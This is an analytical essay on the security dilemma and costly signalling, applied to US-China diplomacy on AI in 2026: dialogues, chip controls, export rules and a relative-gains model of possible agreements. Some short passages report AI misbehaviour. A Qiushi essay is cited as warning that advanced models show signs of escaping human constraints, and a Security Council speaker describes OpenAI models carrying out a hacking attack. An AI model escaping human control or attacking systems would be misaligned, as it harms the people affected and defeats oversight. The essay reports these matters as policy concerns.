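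| **Observers can tell them apart** | A satisfied state can arm without threatening anyone, and an aggressor's purchases give warning, but its attack may still succeed | A satisfied state has no reason to buy attacking forces, and an aggressor gives itself away by buying them |

Jervis thought most periods of history resembled the top right case. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left one, because its leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence a huge advantage. Jervis suggests that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

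Observers also learn least from watching a rival in the top left case, because fear and ambition lead to the same conduct. Historians have long asked whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect a weakening ally. Jervis finds the question somewhat misleading, since German leaders thought war was the best way to do either.

Telling the forces apart is harder than the table suggests, because defensive weapons can also support aggression. Egypt's army could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without its anti-aircraft missiles. Hitler built forts on Germany's western border, and in 1936 his foreign minister explained that once they were finished, France could not march into Germany and the countries of Central Europe would have to rethink their foreign policies.

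### When a frightened state should hold back

In Glaser's theory, a state that wants only safety should consider how powerful it is, how easily it could defend itself, and how likely its rival is to be greedy. Distance, water and nuclear weapons all make defence easier. Glaser doesn't always recommend cooperation, and he accepts that an arms race is sometimes the least bad option.

Suppose the state is deciding whether to hold back a new missile. If the rival is fearful, it will hold back too, and the state gains G. If the rival is ambitious, it will exploit the gap, and the state loses L. With p as the chance that the rival is fearful, holding back is worthwhile if

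p × G > (1 − p) × L

which means that p must be greater than L/(G + L). If G is $2 billion and L is $3 billion, p has to be above 60 percent. If attack is easier and L is $18 billion, p has to be above 90 percent. So two equally peaceful governments with the same opinion of a rival can sensibly choose different policies.

Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could afford to wait until an aggressor had made its aims clear. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other countries' affairs.

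Holding back can also help a state learn about its rival's motives, because a rival that responds in kind shows that it may not be greedy. Glaser thinks that three governments wrongly chose to race and ended up less secure than they needed to be: Germany in its naval contest with Britain, Japan in its naval contest with the United States from the 1930s, and the United States when it built missiles with several warheads from the 1970s.

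### Why a rival's word counts for little

Asking a rival whether it is afraid is unreliable, because an ambitious government will also say that it is. Claiming to be afraid makes its demands look reasonable and may persuade others to lower their guard. Hitler assured the British that he had no territorial ambitions in the West beyond the Rhineland, and most of their leaders believed him.

A fearful government has reasons to mislead as well. If it admits which attack it fears most, the enemy learns where to strike, so it may boast of strength it doesn't have. It may also exaggerate its fears to get more compensation. According to Fearon, such incentives are why rivals can't simply tell each other what they need to know to avoid a war.

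A short calculation shows what a statement is worth. Suppose an observer thinks a rival is as likely to be fearful as ambitious, so the odds are 1 to 1. When the rival does or says something, the observer should revise them like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a fearful state would do it ÷ chance that an ambitious state would do it)

If fearful and ambitious states would both declare peaceful aims 95 percent of the time, the fraction is 1, and a declaration leaves the chance that the rival is fearful at 50 percent. If the rival instead does something that a fearful state would do with probability 0.8 and an ambitious one with probability 0.2, the odds that it is fearful become 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. That would justify holding back the missile where the threshold was 60 percent, but not where it was 90 percent.

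A second act of the same kind would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent, and clear the higher threshold too. But this holds only if the two acts are independent evidence. If an empty treasury explains both, the second adds very little.

An act of this sort is a costly signal, but it helps reveal a state's aims only if an ambitious state would find it harder to carry out than a fearful one would. A lavish state visit is expensive for any host, so it doesn't reveal the host's aims. Kydd (2000) used a formal model to show that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

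For example, suppose a state considers scrapping tanks so that its rival will relax, and the rival relaxing is worth 5 points to it. For each thousand tanks scrapped, a fearful state loses 2 points of safety, while an ambitious state loses 8 points because it was planning to use them. The fearful state would be willing to scrap up to 2,500 tanks and the ambitious one only 625. Either would scrap 300, so doing that proves nothing, but scrapping 1,000 is convincing evidence that the state is fearful.

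If attack is easy, however, catching the rival off guard may be worth 20 points to the ambitious state. It too would then scrap up to 2,500 tanks, so no cut that a fearful state would accept could distinguish the two. Costly signals are therefore likely to fail when attack is easy, which is when they are needed most.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, first tried to reassure the United States with proposals that required him to give up little. He went much further in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and President Ronald Reagan signed on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

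Gorbachev also accepted inspections on Soviet soil. Khrushchev had offered Kennedy two or three a year, while the INF treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first. It also let the Americans keep inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk for up to 13 years. A government that planned to cheat would have found this much harder to accept than one that didn't. But reluctance would have been weak evidence of bad intentions. The Americans themselves had dropped a demand for short-notice inspections almost anywhere, partly because they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own plants.

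On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would unilaterally cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and Soviet forces in those countries would shrink by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. Cuts there and in the western Soviet Union would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

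Gorbachev's list of cuts included assault troops and river-crossing units, which an army needs to advance across Germany but hardly needs to defend itself. A government that was merely short of money could have cut almost anything, so the choice of these units made the cuts better evidence of his aims than their size alone would have been.

American officials disagreed about what all this meant. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) traces how they reached their conclusions, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and still considered it expansionist in early 1987. He changed his mind partly because of Gorbachev's acceptance of American terms for the INF treaty, the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, and Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections and independent courts. By May 1988 Reagan was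 saying that the evil empire belonged to another era, so the troop cuts Gorbachev announced that December can't explain the change.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until November 1987, wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the treaty he wanted, but that neither the treaty nor the retreat from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims. The intelligence agencies looked mainly at Soviet military strength and explained the concessions as a way to slow American rearmament while the Soviet economy recovered. They did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. In an estimate published five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

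The odds rule helps explain how officials could look at the same acts and disagree. Suppose a fearful Soviet Union would make a concession with probability 0.8 and an ambitious one with probability 0.2. An official who began with only a 10 percent chance that the Soviet Union was fearful should have moved to just 31 percent after seeing the concession. An official who thought that an ambitious but impoverished Soviet Union would make the same concession with probability 0.7 had almost no reason to change his estimate, and would have moved only from 50 to 53 percent if he had started from even odds.

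Reagan relied on personal impressions as well as costly acts. He met Gorbachev at four summits, came to like him, and cited his impressions when explaining why he trusted him. Neville Chamberlain had also relied on personal impressions. He met Hitler three times in September 1938, decided that he was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word," and was disastrously wrong. Better evidence about Gorbachev came in 1989, when he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in the army.

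### Whether anyone can know

Some scholars think this exercise asks too much of governments. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, denies that states can signal their intentions in any meaningful way, but spends most of the article on a different objection to Glaser. Even if restraint is rational, some state has to go first, and Glaser himself says that great powers often behave recklessly. A reckless state may attack when a sensible one would be deterred, and the victim's allies may arrive late or stay away.

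Mearsheimer concludes that the first state to adopt Glaser's theory should try to become much stronger than the others, and should even consider preventive war against a rising power. He acknowledges that this may provoke the reckless states further. Such a policy also makes a frightened state look like an ambitious one. The objection is strongest where a single mistake would be fatal, as when L was $18 billion in the missile example, and weaker where a state can hold back a little, see what happens, and survive being wrong.

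In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can hardly ever get the information they would need to trust each other. Rosato examines several famous friendships between great powers, including Britain and the United States around 1900, and finds that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security anyway. In the book's case on the end of the Cold War, Weinberger and the intelligence agencies fit this account well, but Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, fit it badly.

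In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to an earlier article by Rosato. In Glaser's theory, a government can act on what it knows about a rival's motives without being certain of them. Americans can't read the minds of British or Iranian leaders, but they have good reason to worry less about Britain's nuclear weapons than about an Iranian bomb. A government that sees an 80 percent chance that its rival is fearful still has reason to worry, and may well keep its army in case the rival is ambitious. But those odds can also justify an agreement if the government could withstand its failure. Rosato may therefore be right that governments stay uncertain but wrong about how much that uncertainty keeps them from doing.

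*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* criticises Glaser's side from a position closer to its own, arguing that it has given an incomplete account of when military restraint can reassure a rival. One difficulty in the tank example is that even when a cut of between 625 and 2,500 tanks would be convincing, neither government knows those limits, and a state that guesses too high may leave itself open to attack.

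Intentions can also change. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that even perfect inspection can't rule out later aggression, though it can give warning. The INF treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. What Reagan had learned about Gorbachev's intentions did not help predict Vladimir Putin's. But the treaty had destroyed the Soviet missiles, so Russia had to design and build new ones. A concession that is slow to reverse therefore gives some protection even after it has stopped being good evidence of intentions.

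The same dispute continues over China. One of the letters in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) objects to an article that relied on official statements to argue that China's intentions have stayed the same. The letter cites China's clashes with its neighbours and argues that China has taken more risks as it has grown stronger, even if its goals haven't changed. If so, an observer who understands a state's aims could still misjudge what it will do next.

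### What a negotiator can watch for

A negotiator can offer something that eases the rival's stated fear without making the rival stronger. If a government demands a riverbank because it fears tanks, the offer could be a tank-free strip open to inspectors. A fearful government has reason to be interested. A government that refuses every version of the offer and still wants the land probably wants it for another reason, as Israel did in the West Bank. A single refusal proves little, because the government may doubt that the other side will keep its promise.

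A rival's arms purchases can suggest ambition when they exceed what it needs for defence. In January 1939 Mussolini told Chamberlain that Germany was rearming to defend itself. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. His question was a good one, but the same reasoning can mislead. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted to limit Japan to 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, while Japan wanted 70. A Japanese spokesman said his people would conclude that the Americans wanted to keep the ability to attack. States tend to underestimate how threatening they look, so a negotiator should ask how the rival's planners see the military balance before deciding that the rival has more weapons than it needs.

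It also helps to watch what the rival does when it has less to fear. If its neighbours disarm or a border dispute ends, a fearful state should be willing to slow its own buildup, though its generals and arms makers may resist. An ambitious state has a reason to speed up, because the same effort would give it a larger lead.

The negotiator should write down any test beforehand, since people can explain away almost any act afterwards. In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he would not believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany broke the naval agreement of 1935. In March 1938 Chamberlain said that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would contradict Hitler's policy of bringing only Germans into the Reich. Both tests were reasonable, but by the time Hitler failed them in the spring of 1939, he had already taken Austria and the Sudetenland, the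 German-speaking border region that held Czechoslovakia's main defences.

Reagan chose tests that came earlier and were less harmful to get wrong. From 1987 he publicly asked Gorbachev for specific acts, such as leaving Afghanistan and releasing dissidents, and he privately handed over lists of people who wanted to emigrate. Some of them then received exit permits. Letting a few families leave was easy for Moscow, so it was weak evidence by itself, but leaving Afghanistan was much harder to fake.

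Jervis recommends dividing a large bargain into small exchanges, so each side can check whether the other has done its part before risking more. Suppose two states agree to scrap tanks in rounds of 300. Under the first set of figures in the tank example, an ambitious state will complete two rounds and refuse the third. Its rival will then be 300 tanks behind, which it can probably survive, and will know much more about the other state's intentions.

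## What the United States and China say about AI, and why

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and each plans for a possible war with the other. Since May 2024 their officials have discussed the risks of AI, with long gaps between talks. Both governments say publicly that people should stay in control of AI. They disagree about whether China may buy the best American chips, whether there should be international rules, and whose AI is dangerous. In most of these disputes, a government could take the same position whether it feared AI or wanted to win with it, so it helps to compare each government's stated reasons with its actions.

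### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. The talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists officials from China's economic planning commission, internet regulator, industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office among the Chinese participants. Two complaints from the talks remain unresolved. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry, according to the Chinese government's account.

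No second round followed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. Biden and Xi did agree in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the one-sentence statement. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, the Geneva talks led to this statement, but the two governments then did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

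President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, listed the coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment.

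Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, leaving out their earlier talks in Geneva. The ministry's spokesman said that the dialogue took place within the mechanism the two countries use for trade consultations (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The same officials therefore discuss AI incidents, tariffs and farm purchases, which makes it easier to trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

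At the end of Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but neither government has said which incidents would be serious enough for it to use the channel or what it would tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), analysts said the summit mattered mainly because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

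On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what he expected from the next summit. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

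Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November, so the Shenzhen summit may have been the exchange they had promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had cut down the G20's own agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for that meeting. The two leaders will probably focus on tariffs, since their countries extended their trade truce by only two months in September and did not settle its future in Shenzhen.

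### What only one side reports

The September texts are the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The official Chinese account of Shenzhen is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The main source for the American side is Bessent's CNBC interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers at length.

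| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no mention of a new name |
| Next exchange after September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Agreed, according to Bessent | No mention |
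| Coordination against AI risks (Shenzhen) | Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices | Xi called for more coordination; no mention of testing |

The September sentences on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word apart from the name, so the two sides probably negotiated them. The disagreement about the name is harmless, though it is a little odd that the White House announced an agreement on terminology that the Chinese government ignored in its own text the same day.

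The military understanding matters more, but only the American side has reported it. Xinhua quotes Xi as saying the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is close to what Bessent described, but Xi wasn't talking specifically about weapons, and Xinhua doesn't say that Trump agreed. Xinhua's short report may have left the point out, or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as a firmer commitment than the Chinese side thought it had made. Trump had done something like this in September. On the morning of the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, standing next to him, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to develop and manage AI for good.

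Bessent's own wording also varies. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A drone that picked its own targets mid-battle would break the first rule but might comply with the third if a general had ordered the battle. He also did not say whether someone who has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation counts as involved. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

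### Chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and China wants it to loosen them. Roytburg calls this one of Xi's top requests at the Washington summit. Bessent says the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the restrictions. The new curbs also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

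American officials have been open about the military interest behind the controls. When the Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022, it said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons and to make faster and more accurate military decisions. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible." China can't satisfy that interest by promising to use the chips peacefully, because the United States wants to keep a large lead however China uses them.

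The controls may also slow misuse. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American AI companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. But if misuse were the only reason for chip controls, they would be poorly targeted, since they hold back a Chinese hospital's AI as much as a hacker's. A government worried only about misuse should be willing to relax the controls if Chinese companies put good safeguards on their models, while a government that wants a lead would keep them.

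The third interest is bargaining power. In July 2025, after the United States let Nvidia resume selling a weaker chip, the H20, Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the ban had been a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), the short extension of the trade truce pushed technology restrictions into the next round of talks, along with tariffs, Chinese purchases and rare earths, the metals China supplies for magnets and electronics.

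A government that withholds chips to protect a military lead should refuse almost any offer for them, while one that withholds them to bargain has to be willing to sell them for some concession. American policy so far looks like a mixture. The United States sells the H200 and, according to Domino Theory, has not agreed to loosen controls on more advanced designs such as Nvidia's B30A. It may be withholding the best chips to protect its lead and using the rest to bargain. American officials may also disagree with each other. Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's over chip restrictions, but after Shenzhen he played them down, saying that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

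China's obvious interest in AI is economic. In October 2025, an unofficial group of Chinese and American experts agreed on a text saying that both countries see AI and the digital economy as core sources of future competitiveness (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). Fudan CGAIG calls advanced chips a critical hardware foundation for AI, which is presumably why people in China followed the export control talks so closely.

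However, Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, Xi is asking for better access to American chips while Chinese companies leave many of the available ones unbought. Beijing may want the more advanced chips that it still can't get. It may also object to being singled out, as it did in Geneva, whatever its companies would buy. But Bessent is a party to the dispute and has an interest in making the controls look successful.

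Analysts disagree about how the controls affect talks on AI risk. Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, who criticised a policy memo from the AI company Anthropic for not explaining how safety talks could survive "sharper competitive denial". He argued that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying would make such talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the controls out of the AI talks. Mallaby's trade makes sense if the pact would protect the United States better than the lead it would give up, and nobody knows how large that lead would be in five years. If Chinese chips catch up on their own, the United States will have lost its bargaining power without getting anything in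 return.

The earlier arithmetic for relative gains helps explain why the two governments manage trade in some goods much more easily than in others. The weight on the rival's gain (r) should be low for soybeans, as it was for grain, and high for chips, as it was for jet engines. Bessent said in September that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tons of soybeans, although it was behind on other farm goods.

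### Global rules and human control

Trump rejects international regulation of AI, while Xi calls for countries to coordinate. Two days before the Washington summit, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. On the day of the summit he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the new dialogue but said it must not drift toward global governance, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

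American officials have given two main reasons for opposing AI rules. The first is that rules slow innovation. Trump warned of this in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), while Xi asked that AI remain under human control. The second is that rules might let China catch up. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. If that is his concern, he might accept a rule that slowed both countries equally, at least in principle. Kratsios objects to foreign control itself, so an equal slowdown would not address his objection.

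Roytburg notes that Trump's Treasury Secretary was proposing a formal channel with China in the same week that Trump denounced global schemes, and sees some inconsistency between Trump's public statements and his government's private diplomacy. But Trump could consistently want a channel between the two governments and oppose a regulator.

There are at least two compatible readings of Xi's position. The first is that Chinese leaders are afraid of losing control of AI. The best public evidence for this is a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment,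 called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

The Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay was probably not written mainly to impress Americans. That makes it better evidence of the Party's views than a speech at a summit. But it is still only a statement, and it was about global governance, which China would like to lead. A government that wanted a larger role in writing the rules would also have reason to stress the need for them.

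Roytburg supports this second reading. Xi's phrase about human control was close to what speakers had told the United Nations Security Council a day earlier. Roytburg argues that it let Beijing present itself as the responsible party while Trump claimed that China shared his hands-off approach. In July China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It offers developing countries a share in AI so that they don't have to depend on a few American companies. China would gain influence from such an organisation whether or not AI is dangerous.

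The United States has been gathering partners too. On 16 November a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a report that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Shanghai business outlet Yicai (*外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026). Each government objects to the other's international project while pursuing its own, so their conduct differs less than their positions on international rules.

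The United States and China are even closer on human control. Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" and Xi of "always under human control," which mean nearly the same thing. The two governments disagree about who should have the authority to enforce compliance.

### Dangerous models and equal development

American officials describe some Chinese AI as dangerous and some as stolen. In a White House memo before the Beijing summit, Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American companies' most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). China answers that every country has a right to develop AI and benefit from it. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation China launched, warned the Security Council in September against using safety as a reason to deny other countries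 technology. Roytburg reads this as a thinly veiled reference to American chip controls.

The American security interest is credible. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download and alter, and nobody can cut off an attacker's access to a model on the attacker's own computer. But some evidence points the other way. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, told the Security Council about a hacking attack that OpenAI's models carried out on his company in the summer of 2026. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

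Delangue concluded that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI. His company depends on open models, so he isn't neutral. Also, a model that helps defenders because it refuses few requests will also help attackers. Still, his example makes it hard to treat Chinese models as dangerous and American ones as safe. The danger depends partly on what a model can do and who can use it, and a rule about either would apply to companies in both countries.

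Both sides also have commercial interests that they have reason not to mention. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the safety regime they ask for, with its extensive testing and verification. Chinese companies compete by offering open models to customers around the world, and they could lose many of those customers under a strict regime. These interests don't make the safety argument false. The heads of both American companies announced slowdowns of their own development in September, which would be unexpected if safety were only a sales pitch.

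China's claim to equal development can also mean two things. It might mean that a Chinese or Pakistani doctor should be able to use good AI. The United States could grant that without giving up its lead, for instance by selling access to American models. Or it might mean that no country should stay ahead of China by withholding technology, which directly conflicts with the American interest in a lasting lead. Chinese officials tend to speak of AI for everyone's benefit, which fits the first meaning, but selling access alone would not resolve Pakistan's complaint about the denial of technology.

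### What each side keeps at home

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, China also published a draft on 16 October that proposed export controls on 23 of its own AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and large computing clusters. Companies would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

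The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft would give some protection against misuse. Foreigners, possibly including criminals, could still use restricted models over the internet, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse and cut people off, which it can't do once the model is running on someone else's. The exemptions for open-source technology make the ministry's stated aim less convincing, because criminals can download open models too.

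The draft would also keep Chinese know-how in China while letting Chinese companies find users abroad. It would restrict handing over the technology itself but not using it remotely. The American rules of November, by contrast, are meant to stop Chinese organisations from renting American chips remotely, because the Commerce Department wants to deny them the use of the chips. A plausible explanation is that China is further behind in chips than in models, so it can gain from foreigners getting used to its models, while the United States sees little to gain from Chinese companies getting used to its best chips.

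Either government could also use its restrictions as leverage. China already has leverage through rare earths, and American officials said in September that deliveries were falling short of what China had agreed to. A control list for AI would give Beijing another restriction to relax in return for chips. The ministry didn't give this as a reason, and the United States might not offer much in return, since China publishes so many of its models. The timing, between two summits, is consistent with a bargaining motive, but it is weak evidence because export rules take months to prepare.

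Each government defends free trade in some goods while restricting, or planning to restrict, trade in others. China objects to American controls on chips but plans its own controls on AI models. The United States complains about slow deliveries of rare earths but withholds its best chips. Their positions and the interests behind them are more alike than either would probably admit, but this does little to help them agree if each wants more leverage than the other.

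### Which of the interests clash

Sorting these interests into kinds gives a rough picture:

| American interest | Chinese interest | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | The same | Shared |
| Not mistaking an AI incident for an attack | The same | Shared |
| Keeping biological weapons out of the hands of small groups | The same | Shared |
| Not answering to an international AI regulator | Influence in international AI institutions | Different, and compatible if membership is voluntary |
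| Foreign customers for American closed models | Foreign users for Chinese open models | Partly opposed |
| Staying ahead in AI and chips | Catching up, and not depending on American chips | Opposed |

The evidence for the second and third rows comes from both countries. Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A publication from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. It adds that AI might give small groups or even individuals biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and that neither country would benefit from this. Neither government has an obvious reason to fake these fears, because neither could count on a false alarm or an epidemic to make it stronger relative to the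 other.

A shared interest in human control of AI is less certain. Each government clearly wants to control its own AI, but whether it minds the other losing control depends on what it thinks would happen next. If an AI that escaped in one country would harm both, as the *Qiushi* essay implies, the interest is fully shared. If it would wreck only its owner's power stations, a very hostile rival might not mind. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, but not about whom it would hurt.

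Bessent listed what the two countries could do together, but said in the same speech that "our interests will not always coincide." Fisher and Ury would agree. Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks on AI between American and Chinese experts, told Brookings (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Mutual interest is probably the strongest basis the dialogue has at the moment.

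The last row of the table complicates the others. Trump said in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins". If he means it, his r is close to 1 for AI as a whole, and he will check whether every precaution slows the United States more than China. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, faced the same problem on a smaller scale when he announced his company's slowdown in September. He warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which would create a significant national security risk.

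## Which agreements on AI risk could survive the rivalry

Trump and Xi both say that people should stay in control of AI, and both want their own country to be ahead in it. An agreement to reduce the danger has to improve each side's safety enough to outweigh any advantage that side gives up. A version of the earlier condition for relative gains shows how much safety is enough.

### A shared danger against a lost advantage

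Suppose an agreement spares each side an expected loss of D but moves an advantage worth c from the leader to the follower. The leader gains D − c and the follower gains D + c. If r is the weight that each puts on the other's gain, the leader accepts when

D − c > r × (D + c)

which rearranges to

c/D < (1 − r)/(1 + r)

The follower gains more than the leader, so it accepts whenever the leader does.

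Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose D is 10 and c is 2. At r = 0.5, the leader would give up as much as 3.3, so it accepts. At r = 0.8, it would give up only 1.1, so it refuses.

| Weight on the rival's gain (r) | Most the leader will give up when D = 10 | How many times larger than c the danger must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3 |
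| 0.8 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 19 |

A large enough shared danger can therefore outweigh any rivalry short of r = 1. But D is the loss the leader expects, so it also depends on how likely the leader thinks the danger is to be real. If a catastrophe would cost each side 10 and the leader thinks the danger has an even chance of being real, D falls to 5. At r = 0.5 the leader will then give up no more than 1.7, so it refuses an agreement it would have accepted had it been certain of the danger. A rise in r to 0.8 would also have blocked the agreement.

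The remedies differ, though, because better evidence about AI may persuade a government that doubts the danger but won't do much to sway one that believes in the danger but fears its rival more. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged both countries to slow AI development. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that neither leader seemed interested. That reaction fits a low D, a high r or both.

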